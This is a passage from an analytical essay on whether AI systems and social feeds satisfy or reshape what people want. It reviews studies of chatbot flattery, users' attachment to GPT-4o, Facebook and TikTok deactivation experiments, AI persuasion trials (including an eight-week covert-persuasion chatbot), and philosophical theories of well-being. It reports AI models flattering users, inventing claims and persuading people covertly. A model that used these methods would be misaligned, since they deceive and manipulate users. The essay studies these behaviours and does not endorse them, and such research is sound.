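When the developer measures approval also matters. A traveller who gives a thumbs-up for a non-existent booking will find out at the airport and may never use the chatbot again. If the developer trains only on the thumbs-up, the lie still counts as a success. Measuring return visits would catch this lie, but not bad advice that the user never recognises as bad.

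### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X that used the protesters' hashtag. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described relying on it for things like work. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) called GPT-4o "a friend of my heart".

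The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how common these feelings were. Many also complained that OpenAI had taken away their choice, which is a different grievance from losing a model they liked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) later analysed tens of thousands of posts, and the company's conduct was still a major subject.

GPT-4o did help some of the people who approved of it. Some had built their work around it, and others wanted a warm conversation and got one. But if they wanted a friend who cared about them, a warm style alone couldn't satisfy that preference, however often they came back.

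Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems. An automated system gave all three similar average empathy scores, between 8.7 and 8.9 out of 10. But GPT-4o was worse at recognising a crisis. When a child disclosed self-harm, it scored 3.6 on this measure early in the conversation, whereas GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. The newer models scored lower on safe advice because they were more willing to advise on matters better left to professionals.

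These scores may not capture what people meant by warmth, and GPT-5-mini is smaller than the full GPT-5. But if the scores are roughly right, people's affection for GPT-4o was a poor guide to how well it would help someone in danger.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). This suggests few people preferred it strongly enough to keep using it, but the figure probably understates its appeal because people had to select it in place of the default. OpenAI had also used the protesters' feedback to improve the personality of newer models and let users adjust their warmth, so people could get much of the old style in a more capable model.

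### Helping more or flattering better?

Existing chatbots are clearly capable enough to gain approval by flattering people. An eight-billion-parameter model could learn to do it from simulated ratings, and GPT-5.4-mini did it without any special instructions. The claim that cheating needs no greater intelligence is therefore correct for this narrow aim. But flattery produced only modest gains with real people, and the product was already useful without it. The experiments compared flattering and blunt versions of similar models, so they don't show how people would choose between an incompetent flatterer and a blunt expert.

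As models become more capable, they seem to gain approval mostly by helping more, if Caoui's estimates are right. But sycophancy hasn't disappeared. In the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, potentially disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the cause is unclear. Newer models may have behaved differently, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have made fewer obvious mistakes, so complaints about mistakes made up a smaller share of the ratings.

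Greater ability could also make flattery harder to notice. A weak model might praise a bad business plan generically, while a stronger one can find the few good ideas in it and discuss only those. Each statement would be true, and the owner would probably find the praise more convincing. But the stronger model can also see why the plan will fail and explain it tactfully. The selective praise may well win if the developer trains the model on how the owner feels at the end of the conversation, but the warning has a better chance if the developer first waits to see whether the business survives.

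## How far can feeds and persuasive AI change what people choose and want?

A chatbot that wins approval by flattery leaves people wanting much the same things as before. A system could go further and change what they want, as Zinke's machine does, and critics often accuse social media of doing this already. That accusation can refer to different effects. A feed might keep someone scrolling until midnight without changing anything they care about, a chatbot might talk them into one donation they wouldn't otherwise have made, or months of exposure might change their preferences. Only a lasting change in preferences would let a system satisfy people by fitting what they want to whatever it can supply, and researchers have found much less evidence of lasting change than of captured attention or altered choices.

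### Paying people to leave

People worldwide average more than two hours a day on social media, which by the usual logic of revealed preference implies that they like it a lot. One way to test this is to pay some of them to stop using it.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then paid a randomly chosen group to do it just before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised views and reported somewhat higher well-being.

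After a month away from Facebook, users who were free to return used it much less than before. The payment they would accept to leave also fell by 14 percent, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* The month away may have weakened a habit or taught them what life without Facebook was like. Either way, part of their original preference for Facebook depended on their already using it.

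The gains in well-being were small. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* describes two larger experiments before the 2020 election, which compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for one. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person past about two people in every hundred. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04, but as Reason (2025) pointed out, that result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. So these platforms can take up hours of a person's day while making little difference to how they feel.

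### A plan or a loss of control?

Heavy use isn't necessarily a mistake. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a model of "rational addiction", in which using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and the person knows this and plans for it. Learning the violin is similar, because each hour of practice makes the next more rewarding. On this model, a woman who spends three hours a night on Instagram may have considered what the habit will do to her and decided it is worth having.

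The rival explanation is a self-control problem, which means consuming more now than you would have chosen in advance. For example, a student plans on Sunday to watch videos for half an hour each night, then watches for two hours on Monday.

Screen time alone can't separate these explanations, since the planner and the student both open the app every night. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for choices that the explanations predict differently. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, announcing the offer three weeks ahead. Separately, they let a random group set daily limits, without pay, that locked an app for the rest of the day.

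| What the researchers measured | What a rational addict would do | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Use after the payments ended | Keep using less for a while | Used 19 minutes a day less for three weeks, then 12 minutes less |
| Use after hearing about the payments but before they began | Cut down early, to make the paid weeks easier | Cut down by about 12 percent of the predicted amount, and possibly not at all |
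| Interest in limits | Have no need of them | Used the apps 22 minutes a day less, and would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to limits |
| Forecasts of their own use | Be right on average | Guessed about 6 minutes a day too low |

The results after the payments ended fit both explanations, because both allow for habits. Participants correctly predicted that using less now would lead them to use less later, but they hardly acted on this when they had a financial reason to cut back early.

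The limits people set on their own phone use are the best evidence of a self-control problem. Someone following a consistent plan would gain nothing from such a limit, yet 78 percent of the people who could set limits chose ones that restricted their use, and kept them into the final weeks. A participant who sets a limit on Sunday and resents it on Monday has a milder form of the conflict seen in Portenoy's patient, who begged for less access to her stimulator and then demanded it back. Both the limit and the scrolling are choices, so a revealed preference theory has to explain why one should count for more than the other.

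Habits also make lapses add up. Suppose a person's daily use is a fixed amount plus half of the previous day's use. If temptation raises the fixed amount by 20 minutes, daily use eventually settles 40 minutes higher, because 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40. In the researchers' more detailed model, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31 percent) less each day if they had no self-control problems.

People would presumably choose the other 69 percent of their use in advance, so self-control problems don't make the whole habit a mistake. *Digital addiction*, a summary by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that these problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so a limit they had to find in their phone's settings would probably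 have had less effect. The experiment also predates the huge growth of short videos, which may be harder to stop watching.

### Staying because everyone else does

People can also stick to a consistent plan to use something they wish nobody used. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Product market traps in social media* with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked each student how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, or how much they would pay to have everyone give it up. The researchers told students that they would later draw an amount at random and make a real offer to those whose answers implied they would accept it. A student who exaggerated by asking for too much therefore risked missing a deal they would have liked.

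| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, while the researchers ask others to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Every participating student at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A student can consistently ask for $55 to leave a platform while others stay and be willing to pay $24 for everyone to leave, because these are different options. Ordinary life offers only the first. The most common reason students gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist was the fear of missing out. Like the rats that could choose only between cocaine and water, the students had so few options that their choices showed only part of their ranking.

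Users also disagree more than the averages show. On the money measure, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would rather have the platform gone from campus. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users said yes, so which platform more of its users want gone depends on the method. College students may also feel more pressure to join in than older people.

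*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of valuing a product goes wrong for social media because it takes everyone else's use as given. That method makes social media look very valuable. Allcott and his co-authors mention estimates that a single platform provides American users with benefits worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year. A company that relied on such figures would believe it was satisfying preferences, even if many of its users would pay to make its product disappear.

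For all this to happen, the platform only had to become popular enough that leaving by yourself was unpleasant, without changing what anybody wanted. Becoming that popular is easy for a platform that everyone already uses but extremely hard for a new one, however intelligent its algorithm.

### Ranking posts for engagement

Feeds also hold attention through the order of their posts. Most platforms choose that order to increase engagement, meaning clicks, replies and time spent. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) argues that this often encourages anger, since people respond to what upsets them, but acknowledges that the exact role of the algorithms is still unclear.

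*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking feeds in a field experiment, four of them designed to reduce political polarisation. Three of its ten main outcomes changed significantly: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time. The researchers conclude that a platform can reduce polarisation without losing engagement. If so, platforms don't have to make people angry to keep them scrolling, and an angry feed may just be the first version that a company found when it searched for clicks.

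### Talking someone into a choice

Conversation can change a particular decision more than a feed can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Each persuader chatted by text with a member of the public, who didn't know whether the persuader was human.

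In the experiment that involved money, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence.

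This is a choice with real money, so it counts as a revealed preference, but it may not show that anyone's preferences changed. A participant who already cared about hungry children might give more after learning that 50 pence could help one, because they now knew how to get what they already wanted. The sum was also very small, £1 that participants had only just received.

About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and could no longer detect any effect of either kind of conversation. The AI had persuaded people to donate, but there was no sign that it had made them more generous.

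### How capable must a persuader be?

The AI also changed people's opinions on British policies more than the debaters did, by 4.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in the first study. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place, but this didn't close the gap.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers forced the AI to write at about the debaters' length and speed, the gap in persuasiveness disappeared. The number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across people and models, the number of checkable claims closely tracked how far opinions moved, and was a better guide than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when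 a persuader was making things up.

The advantage therefore came largely from producing claims quickly rather than from deep insight into the listener. Earlier experiments support this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain and measured what made the models more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Extra movement in opinion |
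|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in its initial training | 1.6 points |
| Different later training of GPT-4o by its developer, with size unchanged | 3.5 points |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion, for two open models | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Information about the person | 0.4 points |

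The method of choosing replies generated at least 12 possible answers at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. It raised the effect of an eight-billion-parameter model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on more than 56,000 conversations, so the method still relied on a much larger model.

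The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This supports the idea that persuasion can be easier than helping, because a model that doesn't have to be right can make more claims. Newer models are persuasive even without special training. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models, as a group, were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven.

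### Eight weeks of hints

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject with a model that was trying to persuade them, but most people use chatbots for other things. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, it began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, such as one about jobs, and never announced what it was doing.

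Another group used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers also converted people's answers into votes on a hypothetical proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of hints shifted it by 1 point, which was not distinguishable from zero. A broader measure of opinion did show a small effect from the hints.

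The chatbot was capable of persuading people, since the same underlying models had large effects when people discussed basic income with them openly. But the hidden campaign had few opportunities to persuade, because the subject came up in only 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

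Lack of opportunity is only part of the explanation. Among people who did receive the intended arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's. Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A hint in the middle of a conversation about something else contained about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open chat.

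Users who received the hints were also more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company could have its chatbot argue harder, but the persuasion would then be easier to detect. Changing users' minds can also conflict with winning their approval. When Velez and colleagues had a separate model predict which replies users would prefer, it rated the hints above openly persuasive replies to the same messages.

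The researchers held the chatbot back to avoid suspicion, and they changed only its instructions. A developer could train a model specifically for covert persuasion, and it might be more persuasive.

### How much is left later?

The comparison between 1 point and 21 is also slightly biased against the hints, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while users may have seen the hints weeks before the measurement. In several of the experiments, the researchers checked again later.

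| Who did the follow-up | What persuaders argued for | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Policies, with GPT-4o | Full effect | 36 to 42 percent of it after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Policies, with AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Policies, with human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months, not distinguishable from zero |
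| Velez and colleagues | A better opinion of social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 standard deviations after three weeks |

If the 21 points faded at similar rates, about 8 would remain after a month and 3 after most of a year. This is a rough guess because the experiments used different issues and measures. Three points could still decide an election. But to keep people preferring something, a system would have to keep persuading them. A chatbot that people talk to every day has plenty of chances to do so, but Velez and colleagues found no clear sign in their weekly surveys that the effect builds up.

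### What people keep after the feed changes

A feed can have a more lasting influence if it gets people to change their own surroundings. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on one of two feeds. One was a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The other used X's algorithm, which also added posts from accounts they didn't follow.

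Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction. They became 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as crime and immigration, and 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, apparently because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

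This asymmetry could explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on political attitudes from turning the algorithm off. If feeds influence people early and the effect lasts, turning the algorithm off later would miss it, so the result would not show that feeds have little influence.

However, neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The effects that did appear came from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed over the default algorithmic one, and they may not be typical. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take far longer than a few weeks to shift.

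### From opinions to tastes and habits

Nearly all of this evidence concerns opinions on public policy, which may be unusually easy to change. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because many Americans don't have settled views about it. Such opinions rest on beliefs about what the policy would do, so claims about its effects can change them, and nothing in people's daily lives shows whether those claims were true. PsyPost reports that in trials of AI conversations about US presidential candidates, support moved by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. That is much less than in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The studies differ in other ways, but support for a candidate is plausibly harder to change than a view about a policy people had hardly considered.

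A taste, such as a dislike of olives, isn't based on a belief, so hearing 37 claims in fourteen minutes probably won't change it. If a chatbot persuades a man who hates olives to try one, the flavor will give him evidence that no argument can override. The persuasion experiments may therefore make tastes of this kind look easier to change than they are.

Short trials may make habits look harder to change than they are. Paying people to use social media less for three weeks lowered their use for at least six weeks afterwards, without any persuasion. Habits grow through repetition, which a feed can supply in enormous quantities. An eight-week trial of hints about basic income is therefore very weak evidence about someone who has opened the same app fifty times a day since they were fourteen.

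There is also some evidence that removing a preference is easier than creating one. In experiments on housing, immigration and economic policy, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI could make people less confident in their views, for up to 21 days, but not more confident. If the same is true of other preferences, a system might be able to remove people's disappointed wishes but not make them enthusiastic about what they already have, whereas Zinke's machine would do both.

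A small model, with help choosing its replies, can shift an opinion by several points in a ten-minute conversation, but it is mostly unproven that AI can change preferences this easily. To satisfy a lonely man without finding him a friend, a system would have to make him stop wanting one, or want the system's company instead, and keep him that way for years. Nobody in these experiments tried to change a preference that mattered so much to the person.

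## Which preferences make a person better off when they are satisfied?

Suppose a system did change what the lonely man wants. He no longer wants a friend and would rather spend his evenings talking to a program, which is always available. He knows exactly what the program is, and he is glad of the change. He now gets what he wants every day. Whether he is better off depends on whether satisfying a want like his new one contributes to a person's well-being.

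Desire theorists disagree about which desires make a person better off when satisfied. Some count everything a person wants, others only what the person would want after learning more, and others only the wants a person is content to have. Satisfying preferences through wireheading or manipulation may benefit a person according to one of these theories but not another.

### Everything a person wants

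On the simplest theory, satisfying any of a person's actual preferences makes them better off. The best argument for this theory is that nothing seems good for a person who could never care about it. If a man finds opera tedious and always will, a season ticket does him no good. The theory can also explain why friendship and knowledge seem to benefit everyone, since, as Heathwood points out, nearly everyone wants them.

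The obvious objection is that people often want things that turn out badly. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they would be unhappy together.

Heathwood thinks the simple theory can handle the pie case without being changed to exclude the desire for pie. Getting the pie is good in itself for someone who wants it, but it will also frustrate many of his later desires, such as not to feel sick and to go on a hike. If the desire for pie counts for 5 and the frustrated desires count for 40, eating the pie leaves him 35 worse off.

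That reply assumes that the later desires are the same whatever he does. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a case in which you will prefer being single if you marry, and prefer being married if you stay single, so your preferences give no stable standard for deciding which is better for you. A system that can change preferences could produce the opposite problem by making you prefer whatever you end up with. Every outcome would then seem best to you, as it does to the people who come out of Zinke's machine.

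### What a better-informed self would want

Many desire theorists prefer to rule out the desire for the pie altogether by counting only *idealised* preferences, the ones a person would have if fully informed and reasoning well. Someone who knew about the allergy probably wouldn't want the pie.

The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for that person. As quoted in Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), he meant the wants people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and were in the best state of mind for rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt also based his theory on what people would desire if they were fully informed. Their approach deals well with ordinary lies. For example, a customer who is told that only one hotel room is left wouldn't hurry to book it if she knew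 that twenty were free.

However, a person who knew much more might have very different tastes. James Griffin objected that giving someone caviar now would not benefit him, even if he would want it after learning to appreciate it. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) gives the example of a labourer who never studied mathematics. If he were fully informed, he would know the joy of proving theorems and would love a difficult problem to work on, but getting that problem now would do him little good.

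The philosopher Peter Railton therefore treated the informed self as an adviser. In 1986 he wrote that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his actual situation with full information and no errors of reasoning. An informed Griffin would presumably advise his actual self, whose palate is untrained, against the caviar.

But the adviser, your informed self, needs some standard for giving advice. Shemmer points out that if your informed self wanted a life of leisure for himself and hard work for you, we shouldn't conclude that hard work is good for you, because that self might simply enjoy seeing you suffer. Heathwood adds that the adviser might find your ignorance pathetic and wish you ill. One fix, suggested by Richard Arneson's wording, is to stipulate that the adviser's only aim is to advance your well-being. The theory is then circular, because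 it defines your well-being as what someone who wants to advance your well-being would want for you.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that nobody could do the adviser's job, which requires knowing what every possible life is like for the person living it and then comparing them all. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, contrasts this with choosing an ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change your tastes, so you can still compare it with peach. But you can fully appreciate a life of sympathy for others, or one of stubborn insensitivity, only if you are already that sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both might have no character left with which to prefer one of them.

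Rosati also argued that people may not care what their adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her loves it. This is a particular problem for desire theories, because their main attraction was that a person's good had to be something she could care about.

Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove that the adviser is impossible, and that her arguments apply only to theories that require complete information. A theory could require only as much information as the person can know. Fumagalli defends such a theory in *Philosophy of Science*. He requires accurate information about the options and a reasonable degree of consistency, and accepts that how much of each a person needs may vary between choices.

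Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden object that people have no "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences for economists to discover. Fumagalli answers that his theory doesn't need one. Researchers can start from the choices that are consistent with one another, ask factual questions to check whether people understood the options, and track their eyes to see whether they looked at all of them. People who realise that they have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A are often willing to revise one of those choices.

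This makes informed preferences easier to study, but it doesn't show that satisfying them is what makes a life go well. Hausman objects that preferring one thing to another doesn't make it better for you, whatever conditions the preference meets. Fumagalli replies in part that satisfying informed, consistent preferences tends to give people more of what matters for their welfare. That is a good reason to treat such preferences as a sign of welfare, but critics like Hausman can accept it without agreeing that welfare consists in satisfying them. The theory also doesn't help with the lonely man, who already has accurate information about the program and consistently chooses it.

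### Wants that people want to have

Perhaps satisfying a preference makes people better off only if they want to have that preference. This theory, based on *higher-order endorsement*, explains why a man who craves heroin, but sincerely wishes he didn't, seems to gain nothing when he gets it. The explanation doesn't require him to know everything. Railton's formula has the same element, because it is based on what an informed person would want himself to *want*.

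As Parfit's example of agony showed, though, people can be badly off because of desires they would rather not have. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) contains an example that supports a similar point, though Heathwood uses it for another purpose. A smoker resolves to quit and spends a month with almost constant cravings. He never gives in, so he gets what he endorses at every moment, and if only endorsed desires count, he has had a good month. The smoker himself would call it a terrible month, worth enduring only for his future health. If he had died of an unrelated cause at the end of it, he would have been better off smoking.

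A theory of endorsement also shares the weakness of Parfit's global preferences, because a system could change what people endorse. The lonely man, for example, is already glad that he prefers the program. The system would have to make people welcome a new desire as well as install it, but nobody has shown that making it welcome is much harder than installing it.

### The man who turns on radios

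The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in "a strange functional state" that makes him turn on any radio he sees turned off. He couldn't see how this state would give him any reason to turn on radios, even when doing so had no downside. Quinn was arguing about reasons for action, but Heathwood applies the case to well-being. If turning on a radio made someone in this state better off, he would have a reason to do it, so if he has no reason, he doesn't benefit.

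Yet the man does seem to want to turn on radios, at least in one sense of "want". Heathwood explains the ambiguity with an example from Justin Gosling. Gosling badly wants to go for a walk in the country, but he gets a note from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, so he reluctantly visits him instead. Gosling would say that he didn't want to visit at all. But nobody forced him, so a listener might reply that he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk. Both remarks seem true because they use "want" in different senses.

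- A *behavioural desire* is a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about, if the person's beliefs are true. In this sense, people always want to do what they voluntarily do. The strength of the desire depends only on what the person would choose over what.
- A *genuine-attraction desire* is a state in which something appeals to the person, who feels at least some enthusiasm for it and tends to view the prospect with pleasure. In this sense, people often do things they have no desire to do. The strength of the desire depends on how much the thing appeals.

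Heathwood proposes that only the satisfaction of genuine-attraction desires makes people better off. The radio man feels no enthusiasm for turning on radios, so he gains nothing from doing it. Gosling may have been right to make his visit, but he gave up something good for himself to do so.

The proposal also explains how people can sacrifice their own interests. For example, you and a friend might both be longing for the last slice of pizza, but you claim to be full so that she can have it, and you never regret this. If the outcome you prefer is always the best one for you, you acted in your own interest and sacrificed nothing. On Heathwood's theory, you were worse off because the slice was what really appealed to you. Giving it away may have been better for you, though, if you would have been delighted to see her eat it or would have felt guilty eating it yourself.

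His oddest case comes from Fred Feldman. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she hears another visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She realises she doesn't want that either. She would pay more to avoid it than for almost anything else she wants that day, so her behavioural desire is extremely strong, and it is certain to be satisfied. But she was never worried, and her day would have been just as good if she hadn't overheard the remark. If satisfying strong behavioural desires made people better off, anyone could greatly benefit Lois by mentioning disasters that were never going to happen.

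One objection is that a perfectly calm being might pursue goals without any feeling of attraction. If it sets out to win a game of chess and wins, something seems to have gone well for it. Heathwood replies that we should picture a being more like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which wouldn't mind losing, than like Spock from *Star Trek*, who has feelings and even cries. He thinks it is then no longer intuitive that winning benefits the being.

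That seems right about Deep Blue, but many people doubt that Deep Blue has a mind at all. A harder case is a woman whose illness has left her unable to feel enthusiasm for anything, though she still thinks it matters a great deal that her children finish school. If they do, something may have gone well for her.

The distinction also resembles the one between wanting and liking, but doesn't match it exactly. Heathwood treats the smoker's craving as genuine attraction, although neuroscientists use cravings as the standard example of wanting. He also believes that if you are genuinely attracted to something and think you have it, you take pleasure in it. If so, a wirehead who craves the current but takes no pleasure in it once it flows isn't genuinely attracted to what she is getting. She benefits from the electrode only while it genuinely attracts her.

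### Why choices are not enough

If Heathwood is right, revealed preferences alone can't measure well-being. The radio man and someone who loves music might turn on the same radios, but only the music lover would benefit. As with the deceived businessman, a longer record of choices wouldn't reveal the difference.

In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo uses the distinction between behavioural preference and genuine attraction to explain why the economists' approach seemed plausible. They held that people choose what they most prefer and are better off when their preferences are satisfied. The first claim is always true of behavioural preference, and the second is true of genuine attraction. Each sounds right by itself, but they concern different kinds of preference, so we can't combine them to infer welfare from choice. A prisoner who can choose only between ten and twenty minutes of torture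 will choose ten, but getting what he chose doesn't make the torture good for him.

Fanciullo goes further, arguing that the link between choice and genuine preference is too weak for choice even to count as evidence. That seems too strong. People go to the dentist without enthusiasm, but most people who buy strawberry jam like it. He is more convincing when he argues that attraction is hard to measure directly, because people often misjudge their own feelings when researchers ask about them.

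He suggests that scientists might one day find the part of the brain that registers when a genuine preference appears satisfied, and measure apparent satisfaction there. An electrode might then produce the same signal. Since he holds that the *appearance* of satisfaction is what benefits people, sufficiently sophisticated wireheading could be a real benefit under his theory.

### Preferences as evidence

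Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that well-being consists in satisfying preferences of any kind, but still think economists can learn about it from them. On their *evidential* view, people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them under two conditions:

1. The people are concerned with their own interests.
2. They are reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests.

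Giving away the pizza fails the first condition and wanting the cherry pie fails the second, so neither is good evidence of what would benefit the person. A shopper's choice between two familiar brands of soap probably meets both. Economists can use that choice as evidence without knowing whether well-being is pleasure, satisfied desire or something else.

In later work, Hausman listed true beliefs about the available options as a separate condition. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch illustrates all three conditions with a drink containing arsenic. If a woman knows the drink would kill her, correctly judges that death would be bad for her, and is trying to do what is best for herself, she won't drink it. But she might drink it if she were trying to convince the authorities that a city's water is poisoned.

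Economists can't check whether people are good judges of what benefits them without some idea of what is good for people. Hausman bases this idea on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes lives better and illness makes them worse. Hersch wonders why economists would then need to look at choices at all. He thinks the most charitable answer is that economists can use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation in which people choose well, then trust choices in similar situations where no platitude applies, such as choosing between cotton and polyester school uniforms.

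But platitudes could equally support other measures, such as life satisfaction surveys. Hersch argues that when a survey and a record of choices disagree, the evidential view gives no reason to trust the choices. In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) adds that the view's defenders still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough.

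These are serious problems for an economist who wants to rank government policies, but they do little to help someone who wants to satisfy people with little effort. A nurse can use a thermometer to detect a fever, but not after the patient has warmed it on a radiator. Similarly, if a company changes people's choices by deceiving them or exploiting a compulsion, its record of satisfying their preferences improves, but there is no longer a reason to trust that record.

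### Throwing out suspect choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel still judge people's welfare by their choices but don't treat all choices alike. According to Fumagalli, they separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that can affect what people choose but that the economist doesn't consider relevant to their welfare. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the choice varies with the ancillary conditions, it is unclear which option is better, unless some of the choices were mistakes.

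Suppose a shopping website sells a jacket for $60. A customer would pay up to $40 for it when the page is plain, but up to $90 when a clock counts down to the end of a "sale".

| Price of the jacket | Plain page | Page with a clock | Is buying it better for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | Buys | Buys | Yes |
| $60 | Doesn't buy | Buys | Unclear |
| $100 | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | No |

To settle the middle row, an economist would need to show that one of her choices was a mistake. According to Fumagalli, Bernheim defines a mistake as a choice that rests on a view of the options that conflicts with information available to the person, who would have chosen differently without that error. If she could have read in the small print that the clock restarts every hour, and wouldn't have bought the jacket if she had understood this, her purchase was a mistake. The economist can then ignore the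 purchase and conclude that $60 was too much.

This approach usefully gives a range of answers when the evidence doesn't support a single one. Bernheim accepts that it may provide little information when people's choices are very inconsistent. Someone also has to decide which features of a situation are irrelevant to welfare, and choices alone can't settle that.

This definition of a mistake is awkward for cases of manipulation, because a lie produces a mistake only if the customer has information that conflicts with it. If the website completely hides the truth about the clock, her false belief doesn't count as a mistake. An economist could widen the definition to cover information that the seller has. But no wider definition of error will cover a well-informed customer whose tastes someone has changed, because her choices are consistent and she isn't making an error.

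### Options instead of satisfaction

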